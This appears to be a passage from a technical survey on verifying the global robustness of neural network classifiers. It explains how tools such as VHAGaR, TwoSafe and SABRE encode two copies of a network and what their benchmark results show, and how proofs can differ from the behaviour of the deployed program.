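The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and pizzas. It did worst on digits, possibly because it was first trained on colour pictures. In most rows, people confirmed fewer than half of the reported errors for at least two of the three generators, so a tester who skipped this human check would greatly overestimate the number of errors.

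### Where human judgement comes back in

A search limited to meaningful inputs needs someone to decide what is meaningful, but the methods require this work at different stages:

| Method | Human work before the search | Human work on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Global attack on all of Ω | None | Looking at a pair to see whether it matters |
| Li and colleagues, with m₂ | Designing the program and labelling example characters | None to detect a change of prediction |
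| Song and colleagues, Dunn and colleagues | Labelling the generator's training images | Confirming the class of each image |
| DeepJanus | Choosing the curve model and labelling the starting digits | Judging whether the frontier images are valid |

Li and colleagues' method needs the least work per test, because all of the human judgement goes into the generator. Once it exists, a tester can examine any number of characters and networks without further labels. Song and colleagues needed five answers for each of 10,000 images to assess one certified network. If ε is small, the two inputs in a pair almost always share a class, so searching for pairs among generated images avoids much of the doubt about labels. But the tester still has to trust that the generator draws readable characters and covers the kinds that users will submit.

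An automatic validity check still requires this trust. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that accept an image if a VAE, trained on the same images as the classifier, can reconstruct it well. The validators' results matched human judgments 78% of the time overall, but they failed on the DeepXplore digits, many of which have backgrounds that aren't fully black. People judged 75 of these digits valid and 18 invalid. The validators rejected 65 and 60 of the valid digits, respectively, and both accepted all 18 invalid ones.

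The attacks of Zhang and colleagues almost always succeeded on images with grey backgrounds. A filter that accepts only images like the training data can discard such images, even though they are legible and the network is most likely to fail on them.

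## Proving that no harmful pair exists

A program can confirm any pair that a search finds by running the network on both inputs, but a search that finds no pair is only weak evidence that none exists. In the steepest one-input classifier (k = 200), G-FGSM never moves from 0.6, even though there are pairs around zero with a loss near 20. To rule out harmful pairs, a verifier has to check all pairs in a region at once. Every useful classifier has some global pairs, so a verifier can only rule out those that violate a weaker definition of robustness, such as pairs with high confidence at both inputs.

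### Two copies of one network

The usual method describes the network to a solver twice, with the same weights. One copy receives the input x and the other receives x′. The solver then looks for values that meet all of these conditions:

- x and x′ both lie in Ω
- no pixel differs by more than ε between them
- at x, class j leads every other class by at least δ
- at x′, a different class k leads every other class by at least δ′

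A class's lead is its score minus the highest score of any other class. If the conditions contradict each other for every choice of j and k, no harmful pair exists. Otherwise, any solution to them is a harmful pair.

For the one-input classifier with k = 15, one subtraction is enough to prove that no harmful pair exists. The two regions where it is at least 75% confident are 0.146 apart, so none of the infinitely many pairs of inputs within ε = 0.1 of each other can have that confidence in opposite classes.

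Real networks are harder to check because they are nonlinear. Most of the networks in this research use ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the solver fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network becomes linear and the conditions are easy to check. But n undecided ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, and a global problem has 2²ⁿ because it involves two copies of the network. For 20 ReLUs, that is about a million combinations in a local problem and a trillion in a global one. Solvers skip most of them, but the number of combinations in the worst case still grows exponentially.

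Searching a larger region also takes more computation. Near a single image, most ReLUs are either always on or always off, so the solver doesn't have to consider both cases for them. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, counted the undecided ReLUs, those that could be either on or off, in two copies of a network with 1,034 neurons. On average, 17 of the 2,068 were undecided when an eighth of the inputs could change, and 406 when all of them could.

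### An optimiser with an attack inside

VHAGaR, the verifier in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, computes a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. For a chosen class, it looks for the highest lead that a permitted change can still overturn:

maximise δ over all x and x′ in Ω with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, such that the class leads by at least δ at x and no longer leads at x′

Any prediction with a larger lead is safe from such changes. The test is one-sided because it doesn't restrict the network's confidence at x′.

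VHAGaR writes the problem as a *mixed-integer program*, a set of linear conditions in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. An on–off variable a and four conditions describe its output y:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ a,  y ≤ z + 1 − a

The constraints force y = z if a = 1 and y = 0 if a = 0. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, then tightens a lower and an upper bound on the answer. It raises the lower bound by finding a better pair, and reduces the upper bound by proving that part of the search space contains no better pair. A user can stop at any time and still have a valid interval.

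To get a good early lower bound, VHAGaR starts with what amounts to a global attack. It takes 10,000 images with a wide range of leads, from a dataset and from random noise. A version of PGD then changes the images and their perturbations together, raising the chosen class's lead at x while pushing x′ into another class. Like the attacks of Hu and colleagues, it moves both inputs and needs no labels, but it directly rewards high confidence at x. The optimiser can then skip every part of the search space that can't contain a better pair than the best one found.

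The attack also supplies starting guesses for the on–off variables. If a ReLU is on for more than 95% of the successful inputs, the optimiser first tries solutions in which it is on. A wrong guess can slow the search but doesn't affect the correctness of the proof.

VHAGaR also saves work by comparing the two copies. If the permitted change blackens only one pixel, every neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one on–off variable is enough for both. In a demonstration with a 540-neuron digit network and this change, the plain encoding still left a wide gap after ten minutes. With the attack and these comparisons, VHAGaR found the exact answer in 72 seconds. An l∞ change allows fewer savings because every pixel can differ.

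The table shows the l∞ results on MNIST, with a limit of three hours per problem. All leads are percentages of the highest lead the network can give the class on any input, and the figures are averages over pairs of classes.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Highest lead that a change can overturn | Time | Highest found near 70,000 dataset images | Highest lead of any dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
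| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 3.9 min | 26% | 73% |
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 min | 42% | 73% |
| Small convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 min | 12% | 30% |
| Small convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 166 min | 18% | 30% |
| Larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 min | 12% | 42% |

A guarantee is useful only if the lead in the last column is low enough for ordinary digits to exceed it. At ε = 0.1, the proof for the 100-neuron network covers only predictions with a lead above 81%. The most confidently classified digit in the dataset has an average lead of 73%, so the proof, though correct, covers no ordinary digit, judging by these averages. The guarantee for the 2,077-neuron network at ε = 0.05 is more useful because it covers any digit with a lead above 25%.

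The pair that sets the bound may also be visual static, because VHAGaR searches all of Ω. A proof for all of Ω also covers legible digits, but a counterexample may not involve them. For the 100-neuron network at ε = 0.1, sampling near real digits found changes that overturn leads of up to 42%, so the true limit for legible digits is between 42% and 81%. This gap also shows why a failed search is weak evidence, since the largest lead overturned in a search from 70,000 starting images was only about half the largest that a change can overturn.

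The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. VHAGaR solved the 2,077-neuron network in minutes but ran out of time on the one with 550. It gave tighter bounds than Marabou, a general-purpose verifier that the same study adapted to this problem. Over all the tests, which included changes such as rotation and brightness, the average gap between the two bounds was 1.9 percentage points for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. In these l∞ tests, Marabou's upper bounds were uninformative because they were all above 100%, and no input has a lead that high.

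### Tracking both inputs and their difference

TwoSafe, the verifier of Athavale and colleagues, starts by calculating a region that is certain to contain all possible outputs, without first deciding whether each ReLU is active. It refines the region only if it is too large to settle the question. The regions are *zonotopes*, each described by a centre plus fixed multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. For example, if p is such a variable, 0.5 + 0.5p covers every number from 0 to 1.

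A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly, but an undecided ReLU bends it. The program replaces the bend with a straight band wide enough to contain it. If z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the band is

y = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25q

where q is a new coefficient that stands for the approximation error. With two copies, this error becomes a serious problem. Suppose z and z′ differ by at most 0.1. The outputs of a ReLU can't differ by more than its inputs, so the true difference is at most 0.1. But each copy has its own q, and subtracting one band from the other allows a difference of up to 0.55. The errors accumulate over several layers until the region is useless.

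TwoSafe therefore tracks a third zonotope for the difference between the copies. Its starting point is an encoding called a *differential halo zonotope*. For one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this is

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05s

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05t

x − x′ = 0.05s − 0.05t

The coefficient p moves both inputs together, while s and t each move one of them by up to 0.05. With p = −1/3, s = −1 and t = 1, the inputs are 0.3 and 0.4. With p = −1 and the same s and t, they are 0 and 0.1. The encoding covers every pair of inputs in the range that are at most 0.1 apart, and no others. Athavale and colleagues checked the proof of this with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. They also explain why simpler encodings don't work:

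| Simpler encoding | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| x = x′ = 0.5 + 0.5p, with a separate difference of 0.1q | The inputs are always identical, so the verifier misses real pairs |
| x = 0.5 + 0.5p and x′ = 0.5 + 0.5q | The inputs can be up to 1 apart, ten times the limit |
| x = 0.5 + 0.5p and x′ = x + 0.1q | x′ can go from −0.1 to 1.1, which is outside the input range |

After the last layer, TwoSafe checks every combination of two different classes. A confidence above τ requires a lead of more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), or about 2.20 for τ = 0.9. For the two-sided test, the program checks whether one class can have this lead at x while another has it at x′. For the one-sided test, any lead at x′ is enough. With ten classes, a lead of 2.20 over each rival guarantees only 50% confidence, so the check may flag pairs that the definition allows, but it never misses a violation.

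If the result is unclear, TwoSafe halves the range of one coefficient and tries again on each half. Splitting the coefficient p at zero produces two overlapping input ranges, from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, and every permitted pair lies within at least one of them. Splitting the input range itself at 0.5 would make the verifier miss the pair 0.48 and 0.52, because each half would contain only one of the two inputs.

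Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The networks predict whether law students will pass the bar exam (Law), classify particles at CERN (LHC), advise aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) and recognise human activities from sensor data (HAR). These are some of the results:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | τ | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
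|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.5 s | Proved, 2.0 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Undecided | Undecided |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Undecided | Proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Undecided | Proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
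| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Undecided | Counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.8 | Undecided | Undecided |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Undecided | Proved, 11 s |

Any pair that violates the two-sided definition also violates the one-sided one, so the counterexample for HAR at τ = 0.6 settles both tests, including one listed as undecided. For HAR at ε = 0.01, the two-sided definition is known to fail at a confidence threshold of 0.6 and proved to hold at 0.9, but the results at 0.7 and 0.8 remain undecided.

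The ACAS Xu proofs may hold only because no input in the region they cover reaches the required confidence. Athavale and colleagues found no such input there, though they did find some for the other three networks. The region is only part of the input space, with three of the five input variables restricted to ranges at most 0.08 wide.

ACAS Xu was also by far the slowest, although HAR has more ReLUs and over a hundred times as many inputs. The two-sided proof at τ = 0.6 took 168,798 splits on ACAS Xu, while every HAR proof succeeded without splitting. HAR's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which also makes other verification problems easier.

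Athavale and colleagues describe their networks as an order of magnitude larger than those in earlier work, which they say had 15 ReLUs. That figure comes from one earlier verifier, the 2024 tool for the one-sided test. Their comparison omits VHAGaR, which had handled 2,077 neurons that same year. Nobody seems to have run their verifier and VHAGaR on the same networks, so it isn't clear which scales better.

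### Splitting on differences

When a verifier that approximates gets an unclear result, the standard approach is *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into two smaller ones, tries to prove each, and splits again wherever the proof fails. This requires a good rule for choosing what to split on. Local verifiers usually split on whether a certain ReLU is on or off. SABRE, the verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, instead splits on whether the difference between the same neuron's inputs in the two copies of the network is at least zero or at most zero.

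Suppose the difference between a ReLU's two inputs lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The straight-line approximation allows its outputs to differ by up to 0.05 even when the inputs are equal. Once the sign of the input difference is fixed, the output difference must lie between zero and the input difference, so this error disappears. In a tiny example network, splitting on one ReLU's state limited the final difference to between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15.

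SABRE uses values it has already calculated to estimate which split will tighten the final bounds the most. On a network for traffic signs, it solved 33 problems when it chose splits this way and 9 when it chose them at random.

Fukuda and colleagues tested 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. They first ran RaVeN, an earlier verifier that approximates without splitting, and used SABRE only where RaVeN failed. The last column shows the better of two versions that split on individual ReLUs.

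| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by SABRE | Also solved with ReLU splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 problems and left 61% undecided. ReLU splits did better on CIFAR-10, mainly because of the smallest limit, 1/256, where they solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and ReLU splits solved 4. Splitting on differences helps most when the differences are large. SABRE never fixes whether an individual ReLU is on or off, so some of the approximation remains and SABRE may fail to prove a true property however long it runs.

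SABRE's networks are larger than VHAGaR's, but its image problems cover much less of the input space. Both inputs must lie in a box around a chosen image, where no pixel differs from that image by more than 12/256. On MNIST, such a box contains at most about 10⁻⁸⁰⁶ of the input space. The image needs no label, but someone still has to choose it. SABRE also proves only a limit on how much an output can change, as in the definition of Katz and colleagues, and such a limit doesn't rule out a change of class.

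### Training networks that can't change quickly

Proof is much cheaper if the developers plan for it during training. The networks of Leino and colleagues, which abstain near the decision boundary, do this with a limit K on how fast any class's lead over another can change per unit of distance. If the lead is larger than K · ε/2, no change of up to ε/2 can overturn it. The network therefore answers only when

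lead over every other class > K · ε/2

and abstains otherwise. If K is 20 and ε is 0.1, it needs a lead above 1. As the midpoint argument shows, it can then never give different answers to two inputs at most ε apart.

K is an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant, which CLEVER estimates from random samples. K is calculated from the weights, so Goodfellow's objection that an estimate isn't a bound doesn't apply. Each layer can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and ReLUs never stretch them. If two layers stretch distances by at most 2 and 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. The bound holds throughout Ω, so after training, checking a prediction takes one run of the network and no solver.

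This method multiplies the layers' maximum stretching factors, and the product is often too high because one layer may shrink a direction that the previous layer stretched. If each of ten layers stretches distances 20% less in practice than its maximum, the combined bound is more than nine times too large, and the network abstains much more often than necessary. Leino and colleagues therefore include abstention in the training loss, which encourages large leads and small stretching factors.

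This costs accuracy. Leino and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to 36/255 in straight-line distance. It predicted the right class for 77.0% of the test photographs, but only 58.4% were both correct and far enough from the boundary for it to answer. (The ordinary VGG16 of Hu and colleagues, with a different architecture, reached 94.25%.)

If the prediction is constant within 36/255 ≈ 0.141 of each of two inputs, and the network gives them different answers, the inputs must be more than twice that distance, or 0.282, apart. The 2019 experiments allowed a change of 0.005 in each of a photograph's 3,072 numbers, a straight-line distance of at most 0.277. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both cases, any global pair that those attacks could find on this network would include an input on which the network abstains.

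### From the proof to the running program

A proof rules out only the pairs its definition forbids. A two-sided proof still allows disagreements in which at least one answer falls below its confidence threshold, so a system that relies on the proof has to reject every answer below that threshold. Neither a proof nor a global attack detects consistent errors.

The choice of ε needs its own justification. HAR's inputs run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is a 2,000th of each sensor's range. If the real sensors are noisier than that, the proof doesn't cover their errors. When ε is ten times larger, the guarantee holds only for higher confidences. A larger ε isn't always better, because it may include changes that alter the true class.

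Even with a suitable definition and limit, a proof applies to a mathematical model that uses exact real numbers, whereas the program that runs in practice rounds them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Two devices that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores, which can change the predicted class of an input near a decision boundary.

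Rounding can also affect the verifier. The Isabelle proofs for TwoSafe concern real numbers, but TwoSafe calculates with rounded ones and relies on Gurobi, which treats a condition as met if it holds within a small tolerance. TwoSafe and SABRE detect false counterexamples by running the network on each one, but they have no equally simple way to detect a false proof.

The device can differ from the model by much more than a rounding error. The LHC network is meant for programmable chips, which often use numbers with fewer bits. Athavale and colleagues mention QEBVerif, a tool that calculates how far the outputs of a network simplified in this way can be from the original's.

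A two-sided proof can still cover the device despite a difference of this kind, but with a slightly higher threshold. Suppose each score on the device is within 0.01 of the model's, so that leads differ by at most 0.02. If the verifier has ruled out pairs with opposing leads of 2.20 in the model, the device can't have pairs with opposing leads of 2.22. A one-sided proof is harder to extend to the device because it allows the lead at the second input to be arbitrarily small, so a tiny error could reverse it. The verifier would also have to prove that this lead is always above 0.02.
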